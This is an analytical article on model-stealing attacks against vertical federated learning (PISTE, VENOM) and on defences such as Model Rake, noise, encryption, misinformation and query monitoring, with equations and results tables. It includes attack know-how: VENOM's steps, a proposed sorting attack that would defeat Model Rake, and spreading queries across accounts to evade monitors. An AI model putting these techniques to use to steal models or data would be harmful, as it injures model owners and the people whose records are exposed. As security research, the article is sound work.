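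$$\text{error} \ge \frac{e^{2h(x)/m}}{2\pi e}\; e^{-2I(x;\hat z)/m},$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $h(x)$ measures how varied they are. With ten features, reducing the mutual information by 5 units multiplies the smallest possible error by $e$, about 2.7.

This guarantee is weaker than it appears. The derivation assumes that if a fixed mapping turns features into outputs, the output has zero remaining entropy once the features are known, which is true for discrete values. For continuous values without random noise, the mutual information is generally infinite, and the limit on the error drops to zero.

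The measured protection is more convincing. The penalty reduced the structural similarity of CIFAR-10 images reconstructed by four existing attacks from 0.49–0.56 to 0.12–0.23, and it lowered the joint model's accuracy by only 0.24 points.

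## Can a party protect its model by changing the embeddings it sends?

The retailer computes its own embeddings, so it can alter them before sending them to the bank. The PISTE attack fits a surrogate to pairs of shopping features and embeddings, so its surrogate would then be trained on the altered embeddings. But the bank's top model uses the same embeddings to predict defaults, so an alteration that misleads the attacker can also make the joint model worse.

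### Noise, pruning and noisy gradients

Zhang and colleagues compared their own defence, Model Rake, with three simpler ones. The retailer can add a random number with mean zero to every value in an embedding. It can prune the embedding by setting the values smallest in magnitude to zero, so that (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −1.2) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). Or it can add random numbers to the gradients that train its bottom model, then send the trained model's embeddings unaltered.

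The researchers tried a wide range of strengths, such as pruning 10% to 90% of the values, and tuned each defence separately for each dataset. The table shows percentages averaged over the Covertype, SUSY, rice and bank-customer datasets. There were again four passive parties, and the attacker had a tenth of each dataset's rows as auxiliary data.

| Defence | Joint model's accuracy | Stealing accuracy | Agreement |
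|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Noise on embeddings | 83.4 | 80.9 | 90.8 |
| Pruning | 83.8 | 82.6 | 93.3 |
| Noisy gradients | 84.1 | 83.2 | 96.1 |

Most of the apparent protection came from making the joint model less accurate. Noise on the embeddings lowered stealing accuracy by 5.1 points and the joint model's accuracy by 3.1. Pruning lowered them by 3.3 and 2.7 points, and noisy gradients by 2.7 and 2.4. The effect on the joint model also varied a good deal between datasets. Pruning lowered its accuracy by 5.0 points on the rice table but only 0.2 on SUSY. On Covertype, noisy gradients left the surrogate pipeline (78.51%) slightly more accurate than the genuine one (77.96%).

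Noise on the embeddings is weak because the attacker can average it out. If the retailer sends $f_B(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean zero, the surrogate's expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat f_B(x) - f_B(x) - \varepsilon\big\|^2 = \big\|\hat f_B(x) - f_B(x)\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every surrogate, so the best surrogate is still $f_B$. Errors in purchased features, by contrast, don't average out.

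Suppose the retailer's model is a single weight of 0.5, every customer's feature is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. An estimate of the weight is typically off by about 0.5 if it uses one pair, but by only about 0.05 if it uses 100 pairs. The top model can't average out the noise this way, because it gets only one noisy embedding from the retailer for each customer.

The experiments fit this explanation. Noise and pruning protected the bottom models less as the dataset grew, which also gave the attacker more data. They also protected less when more parties split the columns, possibly because each bottom model then had fewer features and was easier to learn.

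Averaging isn't necessary against the other two defences, pruning embeddings and adding noise to gradients. A pruned embedding is still a fixed function of the customer's features, so a surrogate can learn to produce it. Noisy gradients change the bottom model the retailer ends up with, but after training, each pair again contains that model's exact output.

A larger surrogate also helped the attacker. On Covertype, using five layers instead of three raised agreement from 86.19% to 95.12% under noise and from 88.67% to 98.19% under pruning.

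### Two bottom models instead of one

Model Rake gives the retailer two bottom models, $f_1$ and $f_2$. A private hash function, a fixed rule whose results look random to outsiders, assigns each customer to one of them for the whole of training. The retailer puts the embeddings back in the customers' original order before sending them, so the bank trains its top model as usual.

If the two models were nearly identical, this would achieve little. The retailer therefore adds two losses that push their embeddings apart. Let $u_i = h_i / \|h_i\|$ be customer $i$'s embedding scaled to length 1, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the customers in a training batch that the hash assigns to each model. The losses are

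$$L_{\text{inter}} = \sum_{i \in B_1} \sum_{j \in B_2} u_i^{\top} u_j, \qquad L_{\text{intra}} = -\sum_{\substack{i,j \in B_1 \\ i \ne j}} u_i^{\top} u_j \;-\; \sum_{\substack{i,j \in B_2 \\ i \ne j}} u_i^{\top} u_j .$$

The product $u_i^{\top} u_j$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which ranges from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. Lowering $L_{\text{inter}}$ moves the two models' embeddings apart. Lowering $L_{\text{intra}}$ gathers each model's embeddings into a compact region, so that the two regions don't overlap.

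The full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \beta L_{\text{inter}} + \gamma L_{\text{intra}}, \qquad \beta + \gamma = 1,$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. Without it, a model could minimise $L_{\text{intra}}$ by giving every customer the same embedding. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.6 and $\gamma$ to 0.4. The retailer applies the extra losses locally, so it doesn't need the bank's cooperation.

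The defence lengthened training by only 7% to 10% across the four datasets. On Covertype, training took 917 seconds instead of 851.

### Why a single surrogate learns the average

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who fits one surrogate to both models ends up with their average. Suppose both bottom models are linear and multiply the features $x$ by the matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$. The attacker fits a third matrix $A$ to pairs from both groups of customers, $S_1$ and $S_2$, by minimising

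$$L(A) = \sum_{x \in S_1} \|Ax - A_1 x\|^2 + \sum_{x \in S_2} \|Ax - A_2 x\|^2 .$$

Let $\Sigma_1 = \sum_{x \in S_1} x x^{\top}$, and define $\Sigma_2$ in the same way for the second group. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$2A(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2) - 2(A_1\Sigma_1 + A_2\Sigma_2) = 0,$$

$$A = (A_1\Sigma_1 + A_2\Sigma_2)(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)^{-1} .$$

If $\Sigma_1 = \Sigma_2$, this simplifies to $A = (A_1 + A_2)/2$.

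For example, let the two models be the single weights 2 and −1, and let each group contain one customer whose feature is 1 and one whose feature is 2. The first group's embeddings are 2 and 4, and the second group's are −1 and −2. Both sums of squares are $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so the surrogate's weight is

$$\frac{2 \times 5 + (-1) \times 5}{5 + 5} = 0.5 .$$

For a customer whose feature is 2, the surrogate returns 1, while the retailer's models return 4 or −2. More training or more pairs won't help, because a weight of 0.5 already gives the smallest total error.

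The proof assumes that the bottom models and the surrogate are linear, that $\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2$ is invertible, and that $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are equal. Random assignment makes them nearly equal in a large dataset. If $\Sigma_1$ were 8 and $\Sigma_2$ were 2 in the example, the surrogate's weight would be 1.4, closer to the first model's.

For a given $x$, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the embeddings that $x$ can produce. If the hash is equally likely to choose either model and the attacker can't predict its choice, that average is $\frac{1}{2}f_1(x) + \frac{1}{2}f_2(x)$, whether or not $f_1$ and $f_2$ are linear. A large surrogate network might memorise which model processed each auxiliary sample, but that wouldn't help it predict which model the hash will choose for new customers.

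If both models had the same weight, the average would be a perfect copy, so the theorem doesn't show that the average is a bad one. The defence therefore needs the two extra losses, which reduced stealing accuracy on Covertype from 59.95% to 36.87%. Either loss alone protected the models less than both together.

The attacker can also notice that something is wrong. In the example, the surrogate misses every embedding by 1.5 times the customer's feature, and this error never shrinks. A bank that expects a good fit could reasonably suspect that the retailer is using more than one model.

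### How well Model Rake worked

The table gives accuracy and agreement in percent. The "informed" attacker knows that each party has two models, but not which customers go to which model, and trains two surrogates.

| | Covertype | SUSY | Rice | Bank customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Joint model, no defence | 80.41 | 79.97 | 98.98 | 86.72 |
| Joint model, Model Rake | 80.34 | 79.57 | 98.85 | 86.69 |
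| Stealing accuracy, no defence | 78.99 | 79.84 | 98.72 | 86.29 |
| Stealing accuracy, Model Rake | 36.87 | 52.78 | 53.63 | 48.66 |
| Stealing accuracy, informed | 33.32 | 51.03 | 58.83 | 57.02 |
| Agreement, no defence | 93.08 | 97.67 | 99.23 | 97.14 |
| Agreement, Model Rake | 34.15 | 58.65 | 55.07 | 46.28 |
| Agreement, informed | 30.53 | 58.36 | 60.27 | 53.77 |

The joint model lost at most 0.4 points, far less than with noise or pruning, but the surrogates became almost worthless. On two-class tasks, where random guessing would agree with the pipeline about half the time, they agreed with it 46% to 59% of the time. On Covertype, which has seven classes, the surrogate reached 36.87%. Always predicting the most common class would do better, since almost half of the samples belong to it.

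The five-layer surrogate that largely overcame noise and pruning made little difference here, raising agreement on Covertype from 34.15% to 37.32%. The protection also stayed stable when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of parties, the dataset size and the depth of the bottom models.

Model Rake also disrupted feature reconstruction, because reconstruction depends on an accurate surrogate. The table shows the mean squared error of the reconstructed features, where a higher error means better protection.

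| Defence | Covertype | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.065 |
| Noise on embeddings | 0.048 | 0.086 |
| Pruning | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| Noisy gradients | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| Model Rake | 15.87 | 10.73 |
| Model Rake, informed attacker | 15.41 | 9.84 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the change on Covertype as a 580-fold increase, which exaggerates the benefit. They scaled the numeric features to lie between 0 and 1, so guessing 0.5 for everything would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. An error of 15.87 means the generator produced values far outside the possible range. An attacker could clip these values to between 0 and 1, which would reduce the error to 1 or less without recovering any real information. The reconstruction clearly failed, but the size of the error is a poor measure of how much privacy the parties gained.

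### Sorting the embeddings first

The informed attacker did worse than the uninformed one on Covertype and SUSY. Extra knowledge shouldn't hurt, because an attacker can always ignore it and run the simpler attack. These results suggest that training two surrogates in this way was a poor use of the knowledge, and a better attack that uses this knowledge may exist.

One possible attack uses the effect of the defence's own losses, which gather the embeddings into two separate regions. The bank may be able to tell from an embedding's region which model produced it. In the earlier example, all the features are positive, so every positive embedding comes from the model with weight 2 and every negative one from the model with weight −1. If the bank sorts its pairs by sign and fits a line to each group, it recovers both weights exactly.

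The bank wouldn't have to learn the hash either. The top model has learned to use embeddings from both models, and each model has trained on a random half of the customers, so either should work for any customer. The bank could pick the better of its two surrogates and use it for every customer. It would have only half the pairs for each surrogate, but on Covertype that is still about 30,000.

The description of the informed attacker includes no such sorting step. Real embeddings have many dimensions and may not separate as neatly as positive and negative numbers, so this idea needs testing. But the Model Rake results can't rule it out, and they don't show that the defence holds against an attack designed specifically to defeat it.

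### Learning from neighbours

VENOM, the 2026 attack on bottom models, broke Model Rake within a year of its publication. Qinbo Zhang is the first author of both papers. VENOM fits the embeddings themselves, as PISTE does, and also the relations between them, such as which embeddings lie close together. Zhang and colleagues reason that a defence can disturb the individual numbers but must preserve much of this neighbourhood structure for the top model to predict well.

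The attack still needs pairs of inputs and embeddings, so the doubts about how a real bank would get them apply here as well. A machine-written summary of Zhang and colleagues' paper describes the steps:

1. The attacker collects auxiliary samples $x_i$ and their embeddings $h_i$.
2. It trains an encoder $e$, a small network that maps each embedding to a new vector $c_i = e(h_i)$, so that small disturbances matter less.
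3. For every sample, it finds the $k$ nearest and the $k$ farthest others by the cosine similarity of these vectors. $k$ is 10% of the auxiliary set.
4. It freezes the encoder and trains the surrogate to reproduce both the embeddings and the neighbourhoods.

Step 2 uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same item. The attacker makes two slightly different copies of each of $n$ embeddings, for example by adding a little noise, and passes them through the encoder and a temporary extra network to get vectors $z$. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same embedding, the loss is

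$$\ell_{i,j} = -\ln \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{m \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_m)/\tau)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $m$ runs over all the other copies and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1.

With only two embeddings, each copy is compared with the other copy of the same embedding and with two copies of the other embedding. If its similarity is 0.9 to the matching copy and 0.5 to each of the other two, the loss is 0.04. If its similarity to those two is 0.8 instead, the loss rises to 0.55. Training therefore brings the copies of one embedding together and separates them from the rest. The attacker then discards the extra network and keeps the encoder.

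In step 4, the surrogate's embedding for sample $i$ is $\hat h_i$, and the encoder turns it into $\hat c_i = e(\hat h_i)$. The surrogate minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pt}} + L_{\text{KL}} + \alpha L_{\text{near}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{far}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

The first term is PISTE's squared error, averaged over the samples. The second compares the shapes of the embeddings. Softmax turns an embedding $h$ into a probability distribution $P_h$, and the loss is the average KL divergence between the genuine and surrogate distributions:

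$$L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{h_i} \,\|\, P_{\hat h_i}\big) .$$

The embeddings (2, 0) and (3, 1) give the same distribution, so this term depends only on the differences between an embedding's values.

The last two terms draw the surrogate's output towards the near neighbours and push it away from the far ones:

$$L_{\text{near}} = -\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i \sum_{j \in \text{near}(i)} \mathrm{sim}(\hat c_i, c_j), \qquad L_{\text{far}} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i \sum_{j \in \text{far}(i)} \mathrm{sim}(\hat c_i, c_j) .$$

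Averaging over neighbours can reduce noise because their errors partly cancel. With 1,000 auxiliary samples, each sample has 100 near neighbours. If the errors in their vectors are independent, the error in their average is ten times smaller than the error in a single vector. Averaging also blurs real differences between neighbours, which is presumably why the attack keeps the terms that fit each embedding individually.

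Finding the neighbours takes time, since 60,000 samples form about 1.8 billion pairs. According to the summary, an approximate search shortened the attack by 36.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

### VENOM against the defences

Zhang and colleagues report that VENOM consistently did better than standard attacks on six datasets, both with and without defences. Machine Heart lists the datasets as Bank, SUSY, Diabetes, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE. The defences it lists are noise, projection, pruning and splitting a party's model into several branches (as in Model Rake).

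The tests include two newer noise defences, InvL-ENP and InvL-DNP, which use the bottom model's Jacobian to set the direction of the noise. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each feature affects each number in the embedding. Suppose one feature changes its embedding value by 3 per unit and another changes its value by only 0.1. Noise of 0.3 on both values causes an error of only 0.1 units in an estimate of the first feature, but 3 units in an estimate of the second. A defence that uses the Jacobian can add more noise to the values that reveal a feature most precisely. This mainly protects the features, but it also makes the embeddings harder to copy.

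The results below, in percent, are for two passive parties whose bottom models produced embeddings of 128 numbers. They come from a machine-written summary of Zhang and colleagues' paper. The summary may contain errors, so these figures are less certain than those for Model Rake. "Plain attack" means fitting the embeddings by squared error alone.

| Data | Defence | Joint model's accuracy | Stealing accuracy, plain attack | Stealing accuracy, VENOM |
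|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | InvL-ENP | 95.25 | 81.61 | 90.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | InvL-DNP | 69.57 | 52.16 | 61.59 |
| MNIST | Model Rake | 82.41 | 17.44 | 68.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Model Rake | 61.78 | 12.84 | 52.58 |
| Bank | Model Rake | 85.82 | 45.76 | 79.35 |
| NUS-WIDE | Model Rake | 76.39 | 46.82 | 67.51 |

Model Rake again nearly defeated the plain attack, but VENOM closed 70% to 84% of the gap between that attack and the joint model. On the Bank data, VENOM's copy was only 6.5 points less accurate than the genuine pipeline. The InvL defences had less effect on the plain attack than Model Rake did, and VENOM came within 4.4 points of the joint model on MNIST and 8.0 on CIFAR-10.

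These figures also cast doubt on the claim that Model Rake doesn't reduce the joint model's accuracy. On MNIST, the joint model's accuracy was 82.41% under Model Rake and 95.25% under InvL-ENP. Noise is unlikely to have improved accuracy, so the joint model would probably have reached at least 95% without a defence, which means Model Rake lowered it by about 13 points or more. The same reasoning suggests a drop of at least 8 points on CIFAR-10.

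The original experiments couldn't have shown this because they used only tables. Zhang and colleagues justified this choice by noting that separate organisations seldom hold different parts of the same image. On the Bank data, Model Rake's accuracy of 85.82% is close to the 86.69% in the original experiments, though the two tables may not be identical. The defence may therefore reduce accuracy very little on customer records but substantially on images.

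An ablation, which removes one component at a time, shows where VENOM's improvement comes from. The table gives stealing accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Version | InvL-ENP | InvL-DNP | Model Rake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 60.47 | 61.59 | 52.58 |
| Without the KL term | 58.32 | 59.17 | 46.43 |
| Neighbours found without the encoder | 55.46 | 55.85 | 32.03 |
| Without neighbour matching | 53.74 | 54.25 | 24.72 |

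Neighbour matching improved the attack by about 7 points against the noise defences and 28 points against Model Rake. This gain depended on the encoder, because neighbours found directly among the altered embeddings were much less useful.

It's less clear why neighbours help so much against Model Rake. The hash can send two customers with identical purchases to different models, whose embeddings lie far apart, so closeness between embeddings doesn't reliably indicate similar features. A useful model also doesn't have to keep similar customers together. If the embeddings 1 and 3 mean repayment and 2 and 4 mean default, each customer's nearest neighbours have the opposite outcome, yet a flexible top model can still classify everyone correctly. Neural networks tend to learn smoother arrangements than this, though they aren't guaranteed to.

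One possible explanation is that the surrogate's embeddings end up in one of the two regions instead of between them. That would be enough for good predictions, since the top model can use embeddings from either region. The ablation shows that neighbour matching matters but can't confirm this explanation. Checking whether the surrogate's embeddings lie in one region, in both or in the middle would test it directly.

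None of the tested defences was designed to counter VENOM, according to the summary, and no such defence appears to have been published by October 2026. It would have to disrupt the neighbourhoods that VENOM relies on while still allowing the top model to separate the classes. The alternating arrangement of 1, 2, 3 and 4 shows that this is possible in principle, but a bank that owns the top model could study how the model uses the embeddings and adapt its attack.

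Altering the embeddings is also unlikely to stop PCAT, which trains a surrogate through the top model and never compares the surrogate's output with the retailer's embeddings. Noise would hinder PCAT only indirectly, by making the top model less accurate. Under Model Rake, a PCAT surrogate could use whichever of the two regions it reached first, because the top model accepts both. The experiments on Model Rake tested only attacks that fit the embeddings directly and the reconstruction attack that builds on those attacks, so they don't show that it protects against PCAT.

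## Do encryption, altered answers, query monitoring or watermarks stop extraction?

The bank can copy the retailer's bottom model largely because it sees the embeddings. The two companies could use a cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation (MPC), to keep the embeddings secret rather than disguise them. MPC can use secret sharing, which VMask applies to a few layers, across a whole model. Suppose the retailer splits 5 into 37 and 68 modulo 100, as in the VMask example, and the bank splits 20 into 90 and 30. One computer adds 37 and 90 to get 27, another adds 68 and 30 to get 98, and the two results add up to 25 modulo 100. Neither computer ever holds 5, 20 or 25. Addition and multiplication are enough to run most of a neural network, though multiplication requires extra messages between the computers.

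With homomorphic encryption, a single server can run the model on its own. The client encrypts its input, the server runs the model on the encrypted input, and the client decrypts the result.

### What encryption leaves visible

If the companies ran the whole joint model under MPC, most of the attacks described so far would lose something they need. PISTE, SDAR, FORA and VENOM use the retailer's embeddings, PCAT needs a top model that the attacker can run, and model completion starts from a trained bottom model. But the bank would still have to receive the final predictions, and it could train a surrogate on them.

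Suppose the joint model is a logistic regression, so that

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_A x_A + w_B x_B + \beta,$$

and the bank sees only $p$. It has bought the shopping feature $x_B$ of two customers with identical credit histories. For the first, $x_B = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, so the left-hand side is 0. For the second, $x_B = 3$ and $p = 0.731$, so it is 1. The difference of 1 must come from the shopping feature, so $w_B = 0.5$. The encryption worked perfectly, and the bank has still learned the retailer's weight.

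Encryption makes the bank's task harder because the bank then sees only predictions, which reveal less than embeddings. It helps a service that sells predictions much less, because attackers see only predictions even without encryption. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, conclude that neither MPC nor homomorphic encryption prevents extraction unless the owner also restricts or alters the outputs. They expect attacks on an encrypted service to be slower but to succeed as often as attacks on an ordinary one.

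Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, distinguish input privacy, which MPC provides, from output privacy, which limits what the released results reveal. They focus on attackers who want to know whether a particular person was in the training data, but the same distinction applies to model theft. They consider training deep networks entirely in MPC too resource-intensive, so in their system three servers jointly train only the top model on secret shares, while each company runs its own bottom model unencrypted. The embeddings stay private as long as no two servers collude. The servers then release the trained top model, with noise that protects individuals. Recipients get this model without having to extract it, so the design suits companies that care more about protecting their customers' data than their models.

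MPC and homomorphic encryption also make prediction use far more energy. Trieu and colleagues measured the energy that AlexNet, an older network design, used for one prediction on heart recordings. The unencrypted model used 0.0011 watt-hours, MPC between two parties used about 0.5, and homomorphic encryption used 20.

### Leaks from the encryption itself

MPC systems often assume that every participant follows the protocol. *SEEK* (2022) describes an attack by a client that alters its messages during the secure computation. The client can recover the model's exact parameters from how these changes affect the result, even if the service returns only labels. MUSE, an earlier attack of the same type, needed the raw scores.

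A newer attack exploits the fact that MPC programs usually store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so a number that grows too large wraps around to the bottom of the range. Suppose a system can store whole numbers from −50 to 49, and a hidden unit multiplies the input by an unknown weight. If the client gradually raises the input and the output jumps when the input reaches 25, the product must have reached 50, so the weight is 2.

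*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth activation functions. Most earlier attacks of this kind depended on the sharp bend in functions such as ReLU, and a recent exception needed very precise outputs, whereas the new attack works at much lower precision. It depends on inputs that cause a wraparound, so limiting the size of inputs is an obvious countermeasure to test. In VFL, a party can choose only its own part of the input, which should make the attack harder, but these experiments used complete networks.

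### Differential privacy

Differential privacy changes the model itself. A training procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one person's record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each training record, shortens any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, sums the gradients, and adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$.

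This protects the people in the training data, but a model that reveals nothing about any individual can still be easy to copy. If a service returns the average income of a million people, its answer hardly depends on any one of them, but an attacker can copy the service with a single query.

Trieu and colleagues tested whether the noise hinders extraction anyway. Their victim was a small network trained on FordA, a set of engine-sensor recordings in two classes, with $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 2. The attacker queried it with 30% of the test set and an equal number of slightly altered recordings, and received only labels.

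With $\sigma = 0.1$, which is too little noise for any real privacy ($\varepsilon$ was above 10,000), the victim's accuracy was about 72% and the surrogate's was 9.7 percentage points lower. With $\sigma = 2$, the victim's accuracy was about 60% and the gap was only 2.4 points. The extra noise therefore lowered the victim's accuracy by about 12 points and the surrogate's by about 5.

Trieu's team treat a wide gap as a sign of protection and conclude that differential privacy makes extraction harder. But by that measure, the victim model became less protected as the noise increased. When the attacker had only 15% of the test set, the gap also shrank, from roughly 15 points to 5.

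### Wrong answers for unusual inputs

A company that sells predictions can decide how to answer each query. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that attackers mostly sent inputs unlike the training data, and that the victim was less confident about them. Their defence adds a second model, $f_{\text{false}}$, which they train to give wrong answers. For an input $x$, the service returns

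$$y' = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, f_{\text{false}}(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu (y_{\max} - \tau)}},$$

where $y_{\max}$ is the real model's highest probability, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\nu = 1000$. If $\tau$ is 0.9, an input with a highest probability of 0.91 gets almost exactly the real answer, and one with 0.89 gets almost exactly the false one.

Honest customers with difficult images also get false answers. On a flower dataset, Adaptive Misinformation limited the surrogate's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence. But at the settings used, both defences lowered the victim's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%.

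Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023) retested the method with different attackers in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. The table below gives the surrogate's accuracy, in percent, when the defence was allowed to reduce the victim's accuracy by at most one point.

| Victim | Attacker's images | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
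| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.97 | 80.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 43.11 | 40.19 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | 69.08 | 41.71 |
| CUB200 (birds) | Pascal-VOC (everyday objects) | 38.86 | 11.08 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | CIFAR-10 | 92.82 | 87.96 |

With the defence in place, the surrogate lost more than 27 points on house numbers and birds, but only two or three when the attacker's images resembled the victim's. Traffic signs were an exception, because the surrogate lost only five points even though the attacker's photographs were unrelated.

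Every defence that looks for unusual inputs is weakest against an attacker with representative data, whose queries are the hardest to distinguish from an honest customer's. Such an attacker usually makes the best copy.

### Watching whole accounts

A provider can also analyze all of an account's queries together. PRADA, a monitor from 2019, measures the distances between an account's queries and raises an alarm if the distances don't follow a normal distribution. This catches attackers who keep altering the same few images, because the altered versions are unusually close to one another, but it misses attackers who send a varied collection of ordinary photographs.

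*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PRADA on a CIFAR-10 model, with CIFAR-100 images as the attacker's queries. When set to accept 95% of honest queries, PRADA also accepted 95.5% of the attacker's, so it offered almost no protection against this attack.

Their own defence, D-ADD, compares an account's recent queries with the training data class by class. The service stores features of the last 16 or 32 images from each account and groups them by predicted class. For each class, it compares their mean $\mu_a$ and covariance $\Sigma_a$ with the values $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ from training:

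$$d = \|\mu_r - \mu_a\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma_r + \Sigma_a - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_a)^{1/2}\big].$$

It then averages these distances, giving more weight to classes with more queries. If the average exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random answer.

With a single feature, $d$ is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the dogs in the training data, and mean 0 and standard deviation 3 for the images from one account that the model classifies as dogs. Then $d = 4$, although many of those images would look normal if the service checked them individually.

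In the CIFAR-10 test with CIFAR-100 queries, D-ADD reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 87.11% to 12.42%, close to random guessing. Adaptive Misinformation reduced it only to 77.2%. D-ADD worked equally well when the service returned only labels. It lowered the victims' accuracy by at most 0.37 points on the five datasets.

Mei and colleagues assume that attackers have few images like the victim's, because an attacker with plenty of them could train a good model without stealing one. They also tested attackers who mixed a few such images with unrelated ones to avoid detection. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy in percent.

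| Victim | Similar images | Similar images alone | Mixed queries, D-ADD | Mixed queries, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 91.94 | 10.81 | 98.72 |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 73.88 | 13.66 | 81.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 36.28 | 11.01 | 87.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 70.48 | 27.46 | 89.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 33.16 | 14.03 | 61.72 |
| Flowers-17 | 500 | 51.76 | 12.35 | 85.88 |

Mei's team consider D-ADD robust because mixing similar and unrelated images gave worse results than using the similar images alone. An attacker can respond by using only similar images. With 5,000 of them, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 70.48%, and D-ADD is unlikely to flag those queries. The defence removes the substantial benefit of unrelated images, but an attacker with the best data keeps most of its advantage.

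An attacker can also spread its queries over many accounts, a weakness that Kariyappa and Qureshi pointed out in earlier monitors. D-ADD fills each new account's record with training images so that honest customers get proper answers from the start, but this can also help an attacker. If each account gave 16 real answers before the service detected the attack, 50,000 queries would take 3,125 accounts. Opening that many accounts is expensive, and providers can make it harder by limiting registrations.

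Query limits work best against attacks that generate their own images, such as MAZE, which needed millions of queries. They protect simple models much less. Tramèr's team copied a decision tree with 1,150 queries, and an honest business customer could easily send more than that.

### Defending without detection

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that providers can't rely on thieves to send unusual inputs, because large models now learn from broad public data that attackers can also collect. They replace the original model $f$ with a new model $d$, which they train against a simulated thief $\hat f$. The loss is

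$$L = \ell\big(f(x), d(x)\big) - \lambda\, \ell\big(\hat f(\tilde x), d(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a training image and $\tilde x$ a cropped, rotated or recoloured version of one. The first term keeps $d$ close to the original model. The second pushes it towards answers that the simulated thief fails to reproduce. The service uses three such models with different architectures and averages their probabilities.

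The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 surrogates, in percent. One attack learned from the service's probabilities and the other only from its labels.

| Victim | Attack uses | No defence | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 87.36 | 40.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 84.67 | 71.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 58.72 | 15.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels | 72.57 | 55.82 |

The drop from 87% to 41% overstates the protection, because an attacker who receives probabilities can keep only the most probable class, use the second attack and reach 71%. That attack also needed fewer queries, 8 million instead of 20 million on CIFAR-10 and 10 million instead of 200 million on CIFAR-100. The defence doesn't reduce accuracy for honest customers. The averaged model classified 95.46% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.91% for the original.

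Both attacks generate their own images, so these results provide little evidence about attackers with representative data, who were the reason for the new design. Cheng and colleagues report that MISLEADER beat other defences against such attackers, in many tests by more than 5%.

Cheng's team also support the design with a theorem that a surrogate's average errors on real and generated inputs differ by at most $2\rho L_0 W$. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two kinds of input, and $\rho$ and $L_0$ limit how quickly the loss and the models can change. The theorem doesn't establish the team's conclusion that a larger distance makes copying harder, because raising an upper limit on the difference doesn't force the surrogate to make more errors.

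### When the attacker is a business partner

According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), which protections are feasible depends on the setting in which a model runs. Several that work for a prediction service are not feasible in VFL.

In ordinary VFL, the inputs to the retailer's model come from its own customer records. These look like the model's training data, so Adaptive Misinformation and D-ADD have nothing unusual to detect. If the retailer returned random embeddings whenever it became suspicious, it would also spoil the lending decisions it has agreed to help the bank make.

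The retailer can't set a query limit below the number of customers the bank needs to score. PISTE copied the rice bottom models using about 1,800 rows, and a bank may receive that many embeddings in the first minutes of training. A limit could stop a bank from requesting embeddings for people who never applied for a loan, but the attack can work with normal requests alone.

MISLEADER's averaging doesn't carry over easily either. If the retailer trained three bottom models and sent the average of their embeddings, that average would still be a fixed function of the customer's features, like a pruned embedding, so the bank could fit a surrogate to it.

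These defences become useful again if the retailer's interface accepts features as input, because the retailer then sees which inputs the bank chooses. It could reject implausible customer records and would notice a stream of generated ones, but purchased records of real shoppers would probably still get through.

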